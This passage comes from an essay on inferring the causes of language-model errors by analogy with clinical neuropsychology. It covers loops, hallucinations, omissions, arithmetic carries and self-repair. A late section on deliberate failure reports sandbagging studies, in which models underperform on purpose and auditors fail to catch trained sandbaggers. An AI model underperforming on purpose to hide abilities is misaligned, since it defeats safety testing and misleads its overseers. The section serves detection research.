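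Ablation has provided some evidence about one likely cause, induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, which helps the model continue a pattern but can also keep a loop going. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching them off at the start of a loop reduced repetition. Switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

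The feed-forward parts contribute too. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons" in the middle layers that tend to detect a repeating pattern, and others in the top layers that drive the copying. Some of them seem to amplify signals from induction heads. But *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the layers where these neurons are most common only partly matched those where induction heads are most common in Gemma-2B, and showed no strong match in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. A finding about what causes loops in one model may therefore not apply to another.

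Loops remain a problem in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. All the models tested in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) looped at low temperatures. Within a model family, the smaller models looped more, and models trained to imitate a larger "teacher" looped far more than the teacher. Most models also looped more on harder competition problems.

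When a language model gets stuck in a loop, what it repeats may be better evidence of the cause than the fact that it is looping. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, both open and closed, and distinguished loops of numbers from loops of statements. Statement loops were much more common in reasoning models than in other language models, while number loops were equally common in both. Both kinds usually began when the reasoning had reached an impasse, but their triggers differed. Before a statement loop, the model typically wrote a burst of sentences reconsidering its work, and its internal activations shifted.

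A single category for repetition would combine all these cases, along with loops caused by deliberate damage or by the software around a model.

### False statements

A model may state something false because it never learned the right answer, or because it learned the answer but failed to produce it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these two cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. (A "hallucination" is a false or unsupported statement by a language model.) They found that errors of the second kind were common across the models and datasets they tested.

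A model may write that the capital of Australia is Sydney because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use it, and the sentence looks the same in both cases. If it answers Canberra when the question is worded more plainly, it probably had the knowledge and failed to use it. If it answers Sydney however the question is worded, missing knowledge is more likely, although a strong bias towards the wrong answer could have the same effect.

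The distinction matters for repairs because supplying a missing fact helps a model that lacks it but may do little for one that already has it. Simhi and colleagues also found that different models hallucinate on different examples, so they recommend building a separate dataset for each model when training a detector. One model may get a question wrong because it lacks the fact, while another has the fact but fails to use it.

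In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a more specific cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. By default, a question activates a group of features that makes the model more likely to decline to answer. Features that signal a familiar name suppress this group. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

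The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known" features for Michael Batkin. The model then stopped declining and made up an answer, for example that he played chess. The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't have the fact in question.

This mechanism explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not where the particular false answer comes from. It also involves both ignorance and error, because the model lacks the fact and its signal of familiarity is misleading. One false statement can therefore have two contributing causes, just as one drawing error may result from both poor memory and a poor strategy.

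Other classifications sort false statements by their source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites one that separates gaps in knowledge, outdated knowledge and failures of reasoning, and adds cases in which a model invents a value missing from a document it was given. The paper also criticises tests that record only whether an answer is right. Such tests score confident and suitably hesitant errors the same, although a mistaken signal of familiarity should mostly produce confident errors.

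Assigning an error to one of these categories requires some context beyond the output, as scoring a perseveration does in the Benton test. An analyst has to know when a statement was true to call it outdated, and has to check the document to call a value invented.

### Omissions

A model can leave something out of its answer, or it can fail to notice that something is missing from a text. Only the first is an omission in the Benton sense, but the evidence about the second is better. Failing to notice what is missing may also contribute to omissions when a model checks its own work.

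*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Answers were graded by F1 score, which penalises a model both for failing to list missing lines and for listing lines that were still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2 percent, although a simple program could do the task perfectly.

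Three of the models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. Each scored about 99.5 percent when the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems. On missing lines of poetry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention part is responsible, because a deleted line leaves no position for it to link to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something:

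| Model | Average score with unmarked gaps | Average score with marked gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A marker gives attention something to link to, but it also shows where to look, which would help if the model had trouble keeping its place while comparing two long texts. The comparison with added lines has a similar weakness, because a sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem even to someone who hasn't seen the original. The researchers changed the input, not the attention mechanism, and call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

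Later work has sometimes treated this mechanism as settled. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes written by AI, says that the experiment with markers confirmed it. The study's results do show that omissions are still hard to verify. When a panel rechecked possible errors in the notes, it confirmed 32.2 percent of the wrong doses and 24.6 percent of the fabrications, but only 6.1 percent of the omissions. An automated search for better instructions led to having the AI checker go through a list of items and check whether each is present, instead of searching for what is absent.

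Omissions from a model's own answer have other possible causes. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that leave out a safety-critical signal while doing an assigned task, even though they can otherwise report it. In that case the model still has the information, and a direct question should bring it out. If the model can't supply the missing item when asked, it may have failed to retrieve it from the input. Like showing a Benton card again, the direct question tests whether the missing item was available at all.

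The position of an omitted item in the input is another clue to why the model left it out. Language models often use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than information from its beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Omissions that come mostly from the middle would therefore suggest a retrieval problem. If the model omits one kind of content wherever it appears, that would suggest it treated the content as irrelevant.

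### Swapped items

Suppose a model is given the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and answers that Tim loves pie. Pie is in the text, but the model has matched it with the wrong person, much as someone taking the Benton test might draw the right figures in the wrong positions.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three ways that models retrieve the right item. A positional mechanism finds the item by its pair's place in the list, such as fourth. A lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the item paired with it. A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, which an earlier step has already found. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

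In normal use, all three mechanisms point to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They asked what Tim loves in the list above, and in a separate run they asked what Ann loves in this list: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." They then copied the activations at the last token of the second run into the first. The new answer depended on which signal took over:

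| Mechanism | Copied information | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

Any other answer, including the original one, "tea", would not match any of the three mechanisms acting alone.

In a list of 20 pairs, position largely determined the answer for the first and last pairs. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs near the position the researchers had copied, with fewer from pairs farther away. The positional signal in the middle of a list seems to indicate only a rough area.

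Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a small mathematical model, representing the positional signal as a bell curve that widened in the middle of the list. The probabilities this model predicted had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

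The pattern of confusions is therefore evidence about the mechanism. If a model often answers with an item from a neighbouring pair, a blurred positional signal is a likely cause. A faulty lexical signal should produce different errors, perhaps confusing Ann with Anna however far apart they are in the list. But the researchers observed the neighbouring answers after making the signals conflict. To use the pattern for diagnosis, they would also need to show that ordinary mistakes cluster in the same way.

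The researchers also inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, which weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional signal further, especially in the first half of the list. They offer this only as a possible explanation of how information gets lost in the middle of a long text. If it is right, the same weak signal could cause a swap when the model picks a neighbouring item and an omission when it picks nothing, so two error types would share one cause.

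### Wrong sums

Arithmetic is an easier case to study because the correct answer is certain and researchers can predict which digit should be wrong. But knowing how a model gets sums right is not always enough to make that prediction. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located the parts of Llama 3 8B that do simple arithmetic and found that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of rough rules. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. Many such neurons together favour the correct answer, 158.

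Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, they found more relevant neurons for the ones it got wrong. In total, those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer, which only weakly explains the failures.

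Llama 3 8B writes a number of up to three digits as a single token. Models that write one digit at a time have a further problem, because they start on the left while carries come from the right. Before writing the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model must work out whether the other columns produce a carry. The ones add up to 12, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402.

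Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one column ahead when adding. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the ones add up to. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the ones, which the model doesn't take into account. It may then write 3 as the first digit and get 302 instead of 402.

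They tested the idea on five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
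| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | No | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry from the ones | 256 + 142 | No | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the errors occurred where the theory predicts them. Probe results also supported the theory. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the first digit of the answer, a probe could read the last digit from their activations less than 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Llama 3 made no such errors on three-digit sums, which it answers in one token. It answers six-digit sums in two tokens, split between the thousands and the hundreds. It usually got the thousands digit right when the hundreds produced a carry on their own, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the carry began in the tens and had to pass through the hundreds.

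The theory is less accurate about how often the errors occur. A model that looked only one column ahead would have to guess in the last two rows and should be right about half the time, but both models did much better. Such a model would get about 95 percent of first digits right overall, because 9, the total that requires a guess, is the most common and occurs in 10 percent of digit pairs. Baeumel and colleagues calculated 97.4 percent, close to Gemma's 97.1 percent, but they treated all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. The models probably get some information from columns further to the right.

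Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a mechanism that allows for this. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. Its activations seemed to represent the carry as a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", which the model has to round down to a whole number. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, the carry potential is

Φ = (sum of the tens digits)/10 + (sum of the ones digits)/100.

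For 147 + 255, this is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the model's estimate is slightly too low, it falls below 1 and the carry disappears. Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate contains random noise with a standard deviation *σ*. If *δ* is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of an error is

*P*(error) = *Q*(*δ*/*σ*) + *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is greater than *x*. The first term is the risk of losing a carry and the second the risk of adding one that isn't there. The researchers estimated *σ* at about 0.05. The next table applies that value to four short sums as an illustration, although the noise could be different for sums of this length.

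| Sum | Carry potential | Likely wrong answer | Errors predicted by noisy carry | Errors predicted by one-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 1.40 | – | About 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 1.02 | 302 | 34% | 50% |
| 147 + 251 = 398 | 0.98 | 498 | 34% | 50% |
| 142 + 250 = 392 | 0.92 | 492 | 5% | 50% |

The two theories predict the same kind of wrong answer, so a single error of this kind isn't enough to choose between them. They differ on how often the model should get the last sum wrong, so testing it on many similar sums could show which theory fits better.

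In Qwen3-4B, off-by-one errors were indeed most common when the carry potential was close to a whole number, and the formula accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. The researchers also pushed the model's activations toward a larger or smaller carry, which could raise or lower the digit by one. Answers close to the boundary changed after a smaller push than answers far from it, as the theory predicts.

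Their attempt to correct the errors also suggests that the carry is the source. They used probes to estimate the sum of each column and the carry, and replaced the model's digit when it didn't fit these estimates. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a related test, a version that relied on both probes got 86.7 percent of digits right. Giving it the true column sum raised this to 90.5 percent, while giving it the true carry raised it to 96.0 percent. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise found that each digit position has a largely separate circuit and that carries are probably handled elsewhere.

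Errors in larger models fall into two clear groups. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. In a close-carry error, the model adds a carry when a column totals 9 or leaves one out when it totals 10, as in the answer 302 above. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might begin its answer with the digits of 5,555,550 + 123,456.

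Together, these two subtypes covered 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models, 8,081 answers met only the definition of misalignment, 9,347 met only that of a close-carry error, and just 543 met both.

The subtypes also seem to have different causes. Close-carry errors fitted a statistical model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with the same probability *p*, so a sum with *n* close carries is correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the error rate were 5 percent per close carry, a sum with 15 of them would be correct only 46 percent of the time. The fit was not perfect, partly because several of the models tested were more accurate at the last close carry.

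Misalignment depended on how the model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits, with any remaining one or two digits at the end, and it was more accurate when no digits remained. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to use similar groups, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to treat each digit as a separate token, most often shifted it by one. The size of the shift can therefore hint at how a model tokenizes numbers. But multi-digit tokens are not the only cause of misalignment, since models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall.

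Bie and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so they could not confirm that the larger models have the noisy carry found in Qwen3-4B. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for running code, most of the errors disappeared. The few that remained occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its result. A wrong sum therefore suggests different causes when the model has the tool.

### Which distinctions separate the causes?

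Of these errors, only the close-carry error has one leading explanation that predicts where it will occur and that researchers have supported by changing a model's activations, though they did so in only one small model. The broader category of wrong sums has at least two causes, as do repetition loops and false statements. The main explanation for omissions has not yet been tested directly inside a model. Swapped items can come from several retrieval mechanisms, but errors involving neighbouring items point mainly to one of them.

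The table lists finer distinctions that could separate the causes. Some are visible in the output, while others require a second test.

| Error | Useful distinction | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Are numbers or statements repeating? | Statement loops are more typical of reasoning models and often follow a burst of reconsideration |
| Repetition loop | Do the repeated words change under random sampling? | A stable loop suggests copying from the prompt |
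| False statement | Does the model answer correctly when the question is reworded? | If so, it probably had the knowledge and failed to use it |
| Omission | Can the model supply the item when asked directly? | If so, it had not lost the information |
| Swapped item | How far apart are the right item and the wrong one? | A neighbouring item suggests a blurred positional signal |
| Wrong sum | Is one digit off by one next to a close carry, or is a whole number shifted? | The first suggests a carry problem, the second a problem with reading or aligning the numbers |

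Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make some of these errors less often or for other reasons. Before applying a distinction from the table to a newer model, an analyst should check that it holds for that model, ideally by intervening on the suspected mechanism and seeing whether the expected subtype becomes more or less common.

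## Why is the step from error to component weaker in neural networks?

A clinician who reasons from errors to a damaged brain region assumes that minds have separable parts, that damage only takes something away, that the rest of the system stays as it was, and that everyone's mind has the same basic design. Researchers can check these assumptions much more directly in a neural network than in a brain. None holds fully for networks, and they often don't hold fully for brains either.

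### Separable parts and superposition

The smallest obvious candidate for a component is a neuron, one of the units inside a feed-forward part. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, so losing one might not cause just one recognisable kind of error. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) gave this example when it argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

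The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This works as long as few concepts come up at the same time.

In an invented example, a network with two neurons represents three concepts, each as a pair of activations:

cats = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), violins = (−0.5, −0.87).

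A later layer identifies which concept is present by multiplying the current activations by each concept's pair and adding the products. If the text is about taxes, the total is about 1 for taxes and −0.5 for each of the others, so the layer identifies taxes. The table shows what happens when someone switches off a neuron.

| Condition | Text about cats | Text about taxes | Text about violins |
|---|---|---|---|
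| Both neurons on | Cats | Taxes | Violins |
| Neuron 1 off | No concept detected | Taxes | Violins |
| Neuron 2 off | Cats | Tie between taxes and violins | Tie between taxes and violins |

Losing neuron 1 causes an omission, while losing neuron 2 makes the network confuse taxes with violins, which are unrelated. The errors depend on how training happened to arrange the concepts, which could be arranged differently in another network with the same abilities.

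Many researchers who accepted this explanation stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activations into cleaner features. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them easier to understand than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, so explaining a computation with neurons need not involve more units.

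Cammarata made the strongest claim in October. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the confusing neurons in Inception v1 mainly to flaws in the network's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its two poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, and about 7 percent had two related ones.

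These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and suggests that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

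These findings weaken the case that networks are too tangled to interpret, but an analyst who understands what a neuron does may still be unable to link it to one type of error. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron has a single function, but losing it could contribute to mistakes about both software and the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a factual error is unlikely to come from the failure of just one.

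The number of neurons a model needs for each token also grows with the size of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many. So even if every neuron is readable, an error in a larger model could come from more of them.

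Researchers are also unlikely to produce a complete list of a model's parts and their functions soon, because two of the leading teams have turned to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully explain networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes in priorities don't settle the dispute over neurons.

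Brain regions also have more than one function. Poldrack found, for instance, that Broca's area is sometimes active in tasks that don't involve language. But clinicians often only need to locate damage to a large region, and card-sorting errors give some indication of whether it is in the frontal lobes. The corresponding large parts of a language model are harder to tell apart. Roll and colleagues' classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing attention damage from feed-forward damage.

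### Self-repair

The assumption that a damaged system doesn't reorganise itself is doubtful for language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let the rest of the model respond.

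For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose information they would have used. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

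McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in a model trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

Individual attention heads show the same effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculated

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

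If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning the rest of the model has made up for 60 percent of the head's direct contribution. Researchers have found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

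Perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the model's activations before it calculates the scores. Removing a head tends to make the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, including other evidence for the same answer. This kind of self-repair doesn't require another part of the model to take over the removed head's function.

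Self-repair can keep a damaged part from causing visible errors, which may help explain why a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had no detectable symptoms after losing a whole layer. Self-repair also complicates any table of typical errors based on damage to one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing a main circuit, a group of parts that work together, can make other components important, even if they previously seemed to matter little. The errors caused by two faults together may therefore differ from the sum of the errors each causes alone.

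It is less clear whether a network reorganises itself after an ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that ablation activates nothing new. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two core neurons in each that accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They then changed the core neurons' signal by degrees instead of just deleting it. They described its strength with a number *λ*, which is 1 normally, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it favours the opposite answer.

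If an ablation activated a backup, the backup should do nothing special until the signal became weak enough, and then take over. Instead, the contribution of a later component *r* to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line:

*E<sub>r</sub>*(*λ*) = own<sub>*r*</sub> + *γ<sub>r</sub>λ*.

Here own<sub>*r*</sub> is the component's contribution when the core neurons give no useful signal, and *γ<sub>r</sub>* is how strongly it responds to them. A component with a negative *γ<sub>r</sub>* is a counterweight. Suppose own<sub>*r*</sub> is 0.5 and *γ<sub>r</sub>* is −2. Normally the component contributes −1.5, which works against the verdict. When the core signal disappears, it contributes 0.5, which supports the verdict. A researcher who compared only these two states might think a backup had switched on, even though the component followed the same rule in both.

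Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at two other strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. The weights alone partly predicted how strongly a component responded. But the researchers chose components whose outputs were linked to words for truth or falsity, and used a single narrow task, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

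If their explanation holds more widely, forward inference becomes easier, because someone who has measured the counterweights can predict how they will respond to a lesion. The explanation helps less with reverse inference, since the counterweights still hide part of the damage. On this assumption, networks may be an easier case than patients, because patients relearn skills and find new strategies in the months after an injury, while a network's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further.

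### Errors without a broken part

Most of a language model's errors occur when nothing has broken. If the documents used to train a model mostly name a former prime minister as the current one, it is doing what its training led it to do when it repeats that name. A model may also invent a name it doesn't know if training rewarded confident answers more than admissions of ignorance. These errors come from the training data and the training objective, so searching for a failed component would be a mistake.

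A prompt can also cause errors in a model that has the right answer. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added statements suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, although the weights were the same.

The researchers traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which together reduced certain heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent. The result is preliminary, but it shows that the wrong answers alone could mislead someone into concluding that the model lacked the knowledge, or that the heads responsible for choosing an option were faulty.

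Training can even add a mechanism whose effects look like a loss. Developers sometimes try to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A wrong answer from such a model would suggest that the knowledge is gone, even though the model still has it.

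People without brain lesions also make errors. Byrd and colleagues found that reading level was related to the mistakes older adults made on visual tests. But a patient either has a lesion or doesn't, and a scan can often show which. In an undamaged AI model, whether an error is a fault depends on what its developers wanted the model to do. Claude's wrong answers to apparently dangerous questions, for example, could be a defect or an intended safeguard.

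### Different models and changing norms

Norms depend on a test meaning roughly the same thing for everyone who takes it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested how alike models are by comparing all 8,911 pairs of 134 models, using a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In 41 pairs, the two models had such similar abilities that a 40-question test couldn't separate them, but these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions in the full set.

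The answers were so distinctive that 500 selected questions were enough to identify 13 of 14 models. This is useful for checking which model a company is running, but it makes diagnosis harder. Two models with the same score may make different errors only because they are different models.

Networks with similar designs can still respond differently to damage. Hinton and Shallice found that a lesion spared food words in their reading network, but not in a second copy trained from different random starting values. Some average effects of damage carry over between model families, but too weakly to diagnose a single case.

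Norms for AI models can also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model's weights, prompt or decoding settings in a day, and any of these changes may alter its errors. Human norms age too, as generations differ in schooling, but much more slowly. However, two copies of the same model version are identical, unlike two people, so an analyst can run that version thousands of times and collect norms for it alone. The analyst may have to repeat this work after the next update.

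### Deliberate failure

Some errors come from a person or system that could have done better. Benton and Otfried Spreen reported in 1961 that people faking an impairment on the Benton test made a different mix of errors than patients with brain damage did. Their finding is one of the better arguments for recording error types, because a total score can't show whether someone failed in an unusual way.

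Clinicians also use a simpler check for faking, based on questions with two options. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, and on a test of 50 questions would score 15 or lower only about 0.3 percent of the time. A score that low suggests the person recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. However, few people who fake an impairment score that low, so a score near or above chance doesn't rule out faking.

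AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging." A model that hides an ability this way could make a safety test look reassuring. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing would give 10 percent. None scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

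The instruction to underperform had little effect on two of the models, Qwen and Phi. The third, Llama 3 8B, followed it by favouring certain positions, answering E or F 58 percent of the time. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4 percent. Qwen could therefore avoid correct answers, although the instruction to underperform hadn't led it to do so.

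In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) moved the options to different letters. Llama still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1 percent of the questions where the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent of those where it was at A, compared with 38.0 percent overall when it answered honestly. But it gave the same letter before and after the change on only 37.3 percent of questions, short of the 50 percent that Cacioli had required in advance to confirm that it chose by position.

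This pattern would be easy to detect, but it appeared in only one small model, which was openly following an instruction. A more capable model might choose its wrong answers by their content and show no preference for a letter. Chance performance can also hide knowledge. Claude scored 48.1 percent on the questions with harmful statements, about what guessing would produce, but it had answered all of them correctly without those statements.

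Underperforming on only some questions leaves more evidence than underperforming on all of them, because a model that fails easy questions on one topic while answering hard ones on others has an unlikely combination of results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that a test for such combinations caught selective underperformance but mostly missed models that did worse on everything, since they resembled less capable models. Comparing a model's results with its earlier ones could reveal the decline, if the model was not underperforming then too. In a blind exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless ones.

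Some clinical questionnaires, such as the MMPI-3, include scales that check whether a person's answers are valid before anyone interprets them. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking validity first in AI tests too. If a model chose E on every question, sorting its wrong answers into error types would not show what it knows about the subject.

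### Testing a diagnosis by intervention

An analyst who has a model's weights doesn't have to rely on its errors alone. McGrath and colleagues point out that causal research on neural networks has almost the opposite difficulties from causal research in other fields. Researchers know every connection exactly, can read all the activations at once and can run long series of interventions quickly, but the billions of individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

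Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and an analyst suspects a particular attention head. The analyst could test this in several steps:

1. Run the same prompt again with the same settings, to check that the error is repeatable.
2. Find a similar prompt that leads to the answer Canberra, and copy the head's activations from that run into the failed one. If the answer changes to Canberra, the head's output matters for the error.
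3. Copy the activations in the other direction, to see whether they turn the correct answer into Sydney.
4. Do the same with other heads, in case almost any change has this effect.
5. Predict which new prompts should cause the same error, and try them.

Researchers can start every test from an identical copy of the model, whereas a patient gets tired, remembers the designs from the last session and may recover between visits. Researchers can also temporarily replace a component of the model with a working one, which a neurologist cannot do with a patient's parietal lobe.

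An analyst may also have a copy of the model from before the problem appeared. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in specially trained models with the same neuron in the original version, to find the neurons responsible for behaviour the training had added. Benton, by contrast, had to estimate his patients' earlier abilities from their age and presumed intelligence.

These methods make up for much of the weakness of reverse inference in networks. In the experiment with harmful statements, the wrong answers could have come from missing knowledge, a poor choice between the options or a tendency to withhold help. Changing one feature gave much better evidence for the last explanation than counting error types could have.

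Correcting an error by changing a component doesn't necessarily show that the component caused it. Switching off a component that counteracts a correct verdict could strengthen that verdict even if the component was working normally and the problem was elsewhere. Reproducing the error isn't proof either, since Yang and colleagues often matched LLaVA's error profile by damaging the wrong layer. The size of the intervention also matters, and Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a component to zero, or to its average value, disturbs it by different amounts on different prompts. An analyst should therefore try several strengths and check what else changes.

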